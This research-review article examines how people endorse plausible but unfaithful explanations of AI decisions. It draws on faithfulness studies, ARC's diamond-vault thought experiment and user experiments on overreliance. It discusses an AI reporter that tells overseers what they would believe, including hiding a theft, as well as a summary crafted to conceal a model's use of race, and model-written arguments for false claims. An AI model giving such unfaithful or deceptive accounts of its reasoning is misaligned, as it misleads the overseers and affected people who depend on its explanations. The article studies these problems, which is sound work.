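# Human endorsement of plausible but unfaithful explanations of AI reasoning

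## Faithful explanations, convincing explanations and the human as judge

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system produced it. Banks, hospitals and courts have an interest in these accounts because staff need to check decisions and the people affected may want to contest them. But neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are hard to explain because they produce their output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps that nobody wrote by hand and that a person cannot follow by looking at them.

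Explanations take several forms. For a program that sorts texts or images, software can produce a heat map, which colours the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can also explain themselves in words, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes the main ways they do it. A model may write out steps before its answer, which is called reasoning text or a chain of thought. Given the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok", it may label the review negative and pick out "boring" as the word that counted, or state that the label would have been positive if "great" had replaced "boring". A post-hoc explanation is given after the answer to justify it. Researchers also explain models by describing what their neurons or patterns of activity represent.

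People read explanations of AI reasoning and accept them, rate them or choose between them. An endorsement is any such judgment that an explanation, an answer or a translation is correct. People can endorse an explanation because it reads well, even if it isn't true.

### Plausible and faithful

The standard vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing software. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already separated descriptive from persuasive explanations, and worried that methods tuned to human preferences would carry human biases into the explanations.

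An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model refuses a £12,000 loan to a woman who earns £31,000, and the accompanying explanation is that her income is too low for that amount. An engineer reruns the application with the income doubled, and the model still refuses. She then restores the original income and changes only the postcode, and the model approves. The explanation is plausible, since low income is a common reason to refuse a loan, and a loan officer would probably accept it, but it is unfaithful because the postcode decided the case.

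Whether the refusal was right is a separate question. If the woman would have defaulted, the model gave a good answer with a false explanation. An explanation that named the postcode would have been a true account of a bad decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models give of themselves, also points out that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, and that a convincing explanation can misdescribe what drove the answer. Judging whether the answer is right and whether the explanation is true of the model therefore takes separate evidence.

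Jacovi and Goldberg thought this confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. Because legal consequences depend on that belief, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the system could supply.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. This argument is hard to fault when a reader has only the explanation. It applies less to the engineer with the postcode, who ignored how the explanation read and tested what the model did. They allow for something similar in forward simulation, where a person sees an input and an explanation and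 must predict the model's output. People can therefore contribute to a test of faithfulness if it asks them for something other than their opinion of the explanation.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) studies whether a model's answer and its explanation draw on the same parts of the input, a property it calls "inherently inaccessible to human annotators". Three annotators therefore rated only the surface plausibility of 80 explanations, not their faithfulness. The average rating was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 after training meant to align explanations with decisions. With scores this close to the maximum, the ratings could hardly have shown whether faithfulness had improved or collapsed.

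An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, so their decisions become more accurate. Yet every map is unfaithful, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's decision. Any correlation between how good the explanations look and whether the model is right will produce some gain of this kind.

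They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so on some inputs it will not match what the model does, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. An explanation of the lender's model that named the postcode but left out a slight effect of the applicant's age would be faithful enough for most purposes.

### The guarded diamond

The lender's engineer could find out the truth by rerunning the model, but researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, worry about systems whose behaviour nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the best-known version of this problem.

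Their story concerns a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owners to work, so an AI system operates it. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would judge good. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can yield the same reassuring video as one that keeps the diamond safe. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense it has knowledge that its output leaves out, and the problem is to extract that knowledge.

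An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple scenes, where they know the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully in scenes they cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. The predictor and its owners may have different ontologies (sets of concepts in which they represent the world). For instance, the predictor might record what occupies every point in space, while its owners think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator would then find the points where the diamond is and work out which human description covers them. A human simulator instead takes the predicted video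 and works out what a person who watched it would conclude, which may differ from what they should believe.

In the simple training scenes, both reporters answer every question correctly, so the training score gives no reason to prefer either. If the people who label the scenes make a mistake, the score favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is on its pedestal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for stricter oversight than people can currently provide, still uses this distinction to frame the problem.

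In the vault example, too, a faithful answer can be wrong. If a robber fools the predictor as well as the camera, the direct translator will accurately report the predictor's conclusion that the diamond is safe, but that conclusion will be false.

### Endorsement as the test of a translation

When ARC announced the report, it summarized the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One proposal is to let people judge which mapping is right. A translation of the AI's internal knowledge into human concepts then counts as correct if a human endorses it, or would endorse it after learning how the AI represents the world.

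Christiano and colleagues come close to this but don't quite adopt it. They suggest that once people find the true correspondence between a model's concepts and their own, it might "click into place", and that this recognition could then define a loss function, the score that training tries to minimise. But they are not satisfied with "maybe", and want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might face. In a footnote, they instead base correctness on reality. The predictor's concepts and the human's both correspond to the world, and the right translation connects the two through the world, though they concede that they cannot state this precisely. On whether a model "knew" better than it answered, they say that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment" until someone has a formal definition.

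Human judgment has several jobs in these passages, and the objections to each are different.

Endorsement can serve as *evidence* of whether a translation is right. There is a fact about whether it is right, and people's approval can mislead us about that fact. People don't have to be infallible for their approval to be useful, but its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely they are to approve of true translations than false ones.

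Human endorsement can serve as a training signal, with developers rewarding the reporter for answers people approve of. Errors in human judgment then do more harm, because training favors answers that exploit them. A false answer that people approve of earns the same reward as a true one and may be easier to produce. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of evaluation practice in explainable AI (XAI), makes a similar argument about explanations. Some wrong predictions will always come with plausible explanations, and developers who select their methods for plausibility end up with more such cases.

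Endorsement can also be the definition of correctness rather than evidence of it. "People endorsed it, but it was wrong" is then a contradiction, and no experiment could refute the proposal directly. The vault example shows the problem with the simplest version. A human simulator always gives the answer that a person would reach from the video, so an ordinary viewer endorses every answer, and every answer is correct by definition, including the one about the stolen diamond. The clause about learning how the AI represents the world is there to avoid this. It replaces actual people with hypothetical, better-informed ones, which makes the proposal much harder to check, since experiments can only recruit actual people.

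### What an endorsement is worth

The likelihood ratio of endorsement measures how much evidence an endorsement provides. It is the rate at which people endorse true items divided by the rate at which they endorse false ones. Suppose researchers show people 100 true and 100 false items and get these (invented) results.

| | True items | False items |
|---|---|---|
| People endorse | 80 | 60 |
| People reject | 20 | 40 |

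Likelihood ratio = (80 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.33

Someone who thought an item equally likely to be true or false should raise the probability that it is true from 50% to about 57% on learning that it was endorsed. That is a small increase for an 80% approval rate. If people endorsed 95 true items and 95 false ones, the ratio would be 1 and their endorsement would carry no information. A stricter audience that endorsed 30 true items and 3 false ones would have a ratio of 10.

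In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Even if they had been convinced by every explanation for a correct prediction, finding an explanation convincing would multiply the odds that the prediction was correct by only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, which raises an even chance to 62.5%. The 60% figure predates current language models, but *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations of wrong answers persuasive.

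"True" in the table can mean that the answer is right or that the explanation is faithful, and the two meanings can give different ratios. *HIVE*'s 60% uses the first meaning, because the study sorted explanations by whether the prediction was correct. Some of the explanations that convinced people may have faithfully described how the classifier went wrong. In Jacovi and Goldberg's heat-map story, the ratio for answers would be high, but the ratio for faithfulness could not be computed because there are no faithful maps to put in the first column.

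The ratio an endorsement needs depends on the starting odds. If one candidate translation in a thousand is right, an endorsement with a ratio of 1.33 raises the chance from 0.1% to about 0.13%, and it would take a ratio near 1,000 to raise it to 50%. Christiano and colleagues reason similarly in an appendix on choosing between reporters. They would compare how probable a finding is if the reporter translates correctly with how probable it is for a random reporter, and accept the reporter once that ratio outweighs the initial improbability. When endorsement is used as a training signal, the ratio falls towards 1, because training shifts the false items towards those people accept.

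### What the studies measure

To compute the ratio, a study needs separate ratings for true and false explanations. Unsorted ratings give only an overall approval rate, which is compatible with any ratio. Researchers can easily sort answers by using questions with known solutions, but sorting explanations by faithfulness is hard because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, there are no ground-truth explanations to compare them with.

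Studies with human participants have mostly used assessments that don't require knowing how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists the usual ways to assess how explanations serve people: ratings of quality, tasks in which explanations support a decision, and comparison with human-written explanations. It also concludes that perceived plausibility and current proxy measures of faithfulness do not necessarily improve together.

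Researchers do not neglect faithfulness, though they once gave plausibility more attention. In a review of papers from 2014 to 2020, cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. *Position* (2026), which used a language model to read the papers it surveyed, reports that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers over a decade tested their methods on people. Both surveys found low rates of testing on people, but they drew on different sets of papers, and *Position* left out the human–computer interaction venues where user studies are more common, so neither figure represents the whole field.

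Most tests of faithfulness do not involve people. For heat maps, researchers delete the words marked as important and check whether the model's decision changes. For reasoning text, Agarwal and colleagues describe tests that cut the text short or insert a mistake. If the model gives the same answer regardless, the answer probably did not depend on the text. These tests do not measure whether a reader would have believed the explanation.

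One body of work records what people endorse, usually comparing it with the correct answers, and another estimates faithfulness without human readers. Calculating a likelihood ratio for faithfulness requires measuring both in a single experiment. The researcher has to know, independently of the explanation, why the model answered as it did, and the surest way is to control the reason. For example, a researcher could build a loan model that decides by postcode, write one explanation that cites the postcode and another that cites income, and test which one loan officers believe.

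## Experiments in which explanations accompany advice that is sometimes wrong

Many experiments measure whether people accept right and wrong answers without testing whether the accompanying explanations are faithful, because answers are easier to classify as true or false than explanations are.

In the usual design, people judge a series of cases with advice from an AI system, and researchers make sure that some of the advice is wrong. Some people see only the advice, and others see it with an explanation. The researchers compare how often each group accepts right advice and how often it accepts wrong advice. They need the group without explanations because people accept plenty of wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation.

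In an invented example, people who see only the advice accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If an explanation raises those rates to 84% and 60%, the ratio is still 1.4, so their acceptance is no better evidence that an answer is right. If the explanation raises acceptance of right answers to 84% and leaves wrong answers at 50%, the ratio rises to 1.68. The explanation has then helped, even though overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, has not changed.

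*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study, tested whether a person and an AI together could outperform either one alone. Participants received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

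### Explanations written by language models

Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments before chatbots routinely explained their answers in fluent prose. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, in 48 attempts. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 attempts, and the person's final answer matched it in 33 of them. The first response was wrong in 13 attempts, and the person's final answer still matched it in 9. People who went along with a wrong answer reported an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 reported by people who went along with a right one.

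ChatGPT explains its answers by default, so these sessions could not show what effect the explanations had. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions on obscure facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from an invented assistant named Theta. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions; in a pilot, fewer than half of the answers to each were correct, which is worse than guessing. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four, and its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Participants did not know how accurate Theta was and never found out whether they had answered correctly.

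Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, for wrong answers as well as right ones, so ChatGPT was arguing for answers it had not chosen. They state that they use "explanation" to mean support for an answer, and do not assume that it describes how the model reached the answer.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also raised people's confidence and made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Links to sources increased agreement with right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

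Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In the earlier sessions, for example, ChatGPT had claimed that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo while also stating that each had hosted twice. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction than when the explanation was consistent or there was no explanation. A contradiction may therefore help people notice an error, but a fluent, consistent argument for a wrong answer gives them no such clue. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that ChatGPT happened to produce, so the contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in further ways.

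Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively the explanations were written. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, using a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers prompted the model to predict first and then explain, so the explanations were post hoc. One group saw the prediction alone. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

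Participants accepted the model's predictions more often when they saw explanations, but acceptance did not climb steadily with persuasiveness, as the researchers had expected. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase. The increase from mildly persuasive explanations fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the effect tapered off with the extreme ones, which the researchers suspect participants did not find convincing. The researchers had also expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ reliably between the groups.

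When Marusich and colleagues split the cases by whether the model was right, they found that much of the extra acceptance was of wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in acceptance. It would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not make people more accurate. The explanations were also meant to support the model's actual predictions, unlike those that other researchers falsify on purpose.

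The lack of improvement in accuracy is typical. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which pooled studies of older forms of explanation. In those studies, AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

### How accuracy can rise when judgment does not

Some experiments do find that explanations make people more accurate, and this can happen even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, *R* the rate at which people accept right advice and *W* the rate at which they accept wrong advice, then

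accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *W*)

When most of the advice is right, accuracy depends more on *R* than on *W*, so anything that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, tends to raise their accuracy.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in German listings were reasonable. Three automotive experts had settled the correct answers beforehand. Participants received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant in the preregistered test.

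In their data, people accepted 74.6% of right advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They accepted 62.3% of wrong advice with explanations and 60.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The likelihood ratio rose only from about 1.17 to 1.20. The formula gives a gain of 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, which is the whole improvement in accuracy. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right only a quarter of the time, the explanations would have made them slightly less accurate.

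Even the most accurate group in the experiment made the correct decision in 66.9% of cases, whereas participants who accepted every piece of advice would have been correct in 75%.

Mishra and colleagues also tested the effect of showing people the system's partial verdicts. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. By design, the combined verdict was right equally often whether the partial verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was not evidence that the verdict was right, but people still took it as confirmation. When the partial verdicts agreed, participants who could see this accepted 80.0% of right advice and 75.0% of wrong advice, compared with 70.8% and 62.5% for those who could not. The likelihood ratio fell from about 1.13 to 1.07. When the partial verdicts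 disagreed, seeing the disagreement made no difference.

The display could also mislead participants about how the system worked. The model produced the combined verdict in response to a separate request, without using the two partial verdicts, but a participant could easily have mistaken those for steps towards the final advice.

### Reasoning text and arguments on both sides

Chatbots often show users a summary of a model's reasoning text instead of the full text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared such summaries with other types of explanation. The paper reports enough figures to work out the likelihood ratio for each type, and those figures do not support its main claim.

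The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose reasoning text is public, had answered the problems. Each person saw eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a $3 payment. The plan was for 25 people in each of five groups:

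- One group saw only the answer.
- Another saw the answer and R1's full reasoning text.
- A third saw a summary of that text, written by a different model.
- The fourth saw a supporting explanation. A model that had the question and R1's answer, but not its reasoning, wrote up to 250 words on why the answer was correct.
- The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, written in the same way.

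The likelihood ratios below come from dividing the two acceptance rates that the researchers report.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 41.9% |
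| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 40.9% |

The paper also gives precision, recall and accuracy for each group, which imply slightly different rates. These are 60.9% and 53.3% for the answer alone, a ratio of 1.14, and 75.0% and 58.3% for the supporting explanation, a ratio of 1.29. For arguments on both sides, the ratio is 1.44 in both sets of figures. The differences could arise if the precision, recall and accuracy figures left out one participant from each of the other four groups.

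Palod and colleagues report that false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%. All four types of explanation reduced it. This contradicts their claim that reasoning text and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation.

This agrees with the likelihood ratios, as it must, because when half the answers are wrong, false trust equals 1 ÷ (1 + likelihood ratio). The group with the highest false trust is therefore always the group whose acceptance is the weakest evidence that an answer is right. In a footnote, the researchers attribute the awkward figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer shown on its own. That may well be true, but it implies that the explanations helped, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random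 and limited knowledge was common to all the groups.

Acceptance of wrong answers gives the headline claim little more support. Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when shown the answer alone and 54.0% when shown the full reasoning text. The supporting explanation raised acceptance by about four points, which is well within the range of chance for a group of this size. Almost all of the increase from reasoning text was in acceptance of right answers, although the abstract claims that reasoning text and post-hoc explanations increased acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness".

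The case for showing arguments on both sides is also weaker than it looks. The group that saw them had the best likelihood ratio and accepted the fewest wrong answers, 7.3 points fewer than the answer-only group. But a rough calculation that treats each judgment as independent gives that difference a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 7.2 points. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 1.12 to 1.86 with arguments on both sides and from about 0.87 to 1.43 with the answer alone. These intervals overlap heavily, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because each person made eight judgments. The main text reports no significance tests. It also describes arguments on both sides as the only format that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone, but the summary of the reasoning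 text did both too, by smaller margins.

One of the two better-supported results is that the full reasoning text and the supporting explanation each raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. Each increase is a little over twice the standard error, which is suggestive but would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing four formats with the same baseline.

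The other finding is that participants more often said an explanation had helped them understand how the model, R1, reached its answer when they saw a supporting explanation than when they saw R1's full reasoning text. Asked after each problem, they said so for 83.0% of the supporting explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. R1 wrote the reasoning texts while working out its answers, but the model that wrote the supporting explanations had no access to that reasoning. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. It shows that people can credit an explanation with insight into R1's reasoning even when it was written without access to that reasoning. It does not prove that people prefer unfaithful explanations, because nobody measured how faithful R1's text was, and the length and repetitiveness of raw reasoning text may have lowered its ratings.

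Based on the paper's percentages, participants found the reasoning text helpful in 113 judgments and unhelpful in 87.

| Reasoning text | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 1.05 |
| Unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 2.34 |

When people felt that the text had shown them how the model got its answer, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. They were far better at telling the two apart when they felt it had not. But they rated the text after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

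The researchers designed the experiment for people who cannot check an answer, and they recorded how well participants knew each problem. On problems participants said they could not solve, those shown only the answer judged correctly 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Accuracy was 58.9% with the full reasoning text and 56.7% with arguments on both sides. The reasoning text also led to less false trust than arguments on both sides, so the researchers' data give no reason to prefer the latter for these problems. Experts such as clinicians might respond differently to all of these formats.

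Another experiment gives some support for showing people arguments on both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), people checked factual claims with help from a language model and relied too heavily on its explanations when they were wrong. Showing them one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than using a search engine. The experiment had 16 people per condition, even fewer than the one by Palod and colleagues.

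Asking a model to argue both for and against its answer seems sensible, because it brings out some of the possible objections. How much it helps must depend on the quality of those objections. In one example from the paper by Palod and colleagues, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result, but R1 had made none of them. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell this filler from a real objection, and could reject a correct answer because the model was obliged to say something against it.

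### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and describing the AI's reasoning does not do this by itself. They also think that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so the benefits will usually be small.

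*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze and was sometimes wrong. The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain by it, and so accept bad advice when checking takes too much effort. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's suggestion easier to check. Explanations that were hard to use did not have this benefit. The size of the reward for a correct answer also affected overreliance, as the theory predicts.

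This is the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, and it is consistent with the less encouraging results. An explanation of a chemistry answer does little for someone who doesn't know enough chemistry to check it. An explanation of why a used car seems fairly priced may be easy to follow, but it adds no new evidence about the car, as Mishra and colleagues point out about their own experiment. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that showing people how a model arrived at a prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors. People seemed to focus on the model's reasoning at the expense of the case itself.

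But an explanation can make an answer checkable without being faithful. If the AI guessed the exit of the maze and drew a route to it afterwards, someone who traces the route still learns that the exit can be reached, even though the route is a false account of how the AI chose it. Conversely, a note that the lender's model had relied on postcode would be faithful, but it would not help the loan officer check whether the applicant would have repaid the money.

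If checking matters most, giving people the underlying evidence should help more than explaining the answer. The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests this, since sources helped, though people opened them only 22% to 28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Warren, Sun and colleagues suspect that the sources helped partly because links look credible. They put the evidence inside the task instead of linking to it.

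The 208 participants saw claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. Some also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In trial sessions, the researchers had asked whether each claim was true, but people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and set a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

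| What people saw with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.05 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.93 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.22 |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment detected neither benefit nor harm from explanations. In all three groups, a participant's acceptance of a verdict was better evidence that it was correct than in any group that Palod and colleagues tested. Warren and colleagues credit the documents for this, which is a reasonable guess, but every participant had access to them, so their effect cannot be isolated. Participants could also turn down a verdict by asking for more research, which probably lowered acceptance of doubtful verdicts because it commits them to less than declaring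 the answer wrong.

Participants used 62.6% of the model's verdicts when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low, even though they could see the evidence with one click. The experiment used eight claims, balanced so that the model was equally likely to be wrong at either level of certainty. Participants had no way of knowing this, and in a real system high certainty might be a good reason to trust a verdict.

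Explanations reduced how much people read. About 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who saw the uncertainty explained and 57% of those who saw the verdict explained. Some participants used the documents to catch a bad explanation, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". But many others seem to have left some of the evidence unread because they had a written explanation.

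## Experiments with empty, false or altered explanations

Researchers can work around the lack of ground-truth explanations by introducing faults themselves. If they write an explanation with no content, or delete a step from a sound one, they know what is wrong with it before anyone reads it. They can then compare how often people endorse the faulty version with how often people endorse a good one.

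Counting how many people accept a faulty explanation measures different things depending on the fault. An argument for a false headline tests whether people notice a wrong answer, and reasoning with a missing step may contain no false statement. Only an explanation that misdescribes the model tests whether people notice unfaithfulness, and researchers have more often planted other faults.

### Explanations with no content

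Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took their idea from a 1978 experiment in which Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request.

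Eiband and colleagues adapted the photocopier experiment to a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was of a recommendation. The other ten saw "placebic" explanations, which were phrased as reasons but gave no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

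Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm's workings more understandable, compared with nine of the ten who saw real ones. All 30 participants had a background in IT, so unfamiliarity with algorithms is unlikely to explain this result.

The app also recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. One of the supposedly empty explanations contained the promise that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", which is a claim about the diet. The four people who chose the salad after seeing empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to this promise and not, as in the photocopier effect, to the mere form of an explanation. Four people out of ten against none is also weak evidence (p ≈ 0.09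 on an exact test), and Eiband and colleagues treat their results as descriptive only.

They suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Kim and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues compared explanations of wrong advice with no explanation, so some of the extra agreement they found could have come from the presence of an explanation, whatever it contained.

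### A summary that leaves out the real reason

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a program for bail decisions that classed defendants as risky or not risky, using readable rules that included race and gender. They asked experts in law and criminal justice whether they would trust the program, showing them either the rules or a summary. The summary closely matched the program's predictions but left out race and gender, and cited acceptable factors such as previous jail time. Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program if they saw the summary instead of the rules.

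The experts' standards were sensible, since they distrusted the program when they could see that it used race. They misjudged it because the summary left out its use of race.

Developers often test such a summary by its fidelity, meaning how often its output matches the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a summary with perfect fidelity can still mislead, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. Someone who had memorised such a summary could predict every decision the program makes without knowing that race played any part.

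This experiment still does not give a likelihood ratio for faithfulness, because the researchers asked experts whether they trusted the program, not whether they thought the summary described it accurately. The researchers also designed the summary to mislead, so the figure of 9.8 is evidence of what a motivated designer can achieve rather than of how often ordinary explanations have the same effect.

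Putting explanations side by side may help people notice a bad one. In experiments reported in *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's responses whatever type of explanation came with them. When they could compare several responses, they trusted those with explanations more, and false explanations lowered their trust. But they most trusted responses with post-hoc explanations, which need not describe how the model reached its answer.

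Comparing explanations also helps people find the true one only if it is among the options. Experts who saw the bail program's rules next to the summary would surely have spotted the difference, but a researcher who already has the rules doesn't need experts to pick out the true account. When nobody has a true account, people can only choose the best of several false ones.

### Arguments for false claims

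Language models can write an argument for almost any claim, which makes it easy to generate explanations that support wrong answers. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

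The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports a wrong verdict. GPT-3 had not reached these verdicts itself, so the experiment shows how explanations affect belief in an answer, not whether people can recognise a faithful explanation.

The wrong verdict alone accounted for most of the effect. In the researchers' regression, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or roughly 40% to 45%.

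Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the limits of the rating scale could explain the difference. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings were on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations would have had more room to change them, even without being more persuasive.

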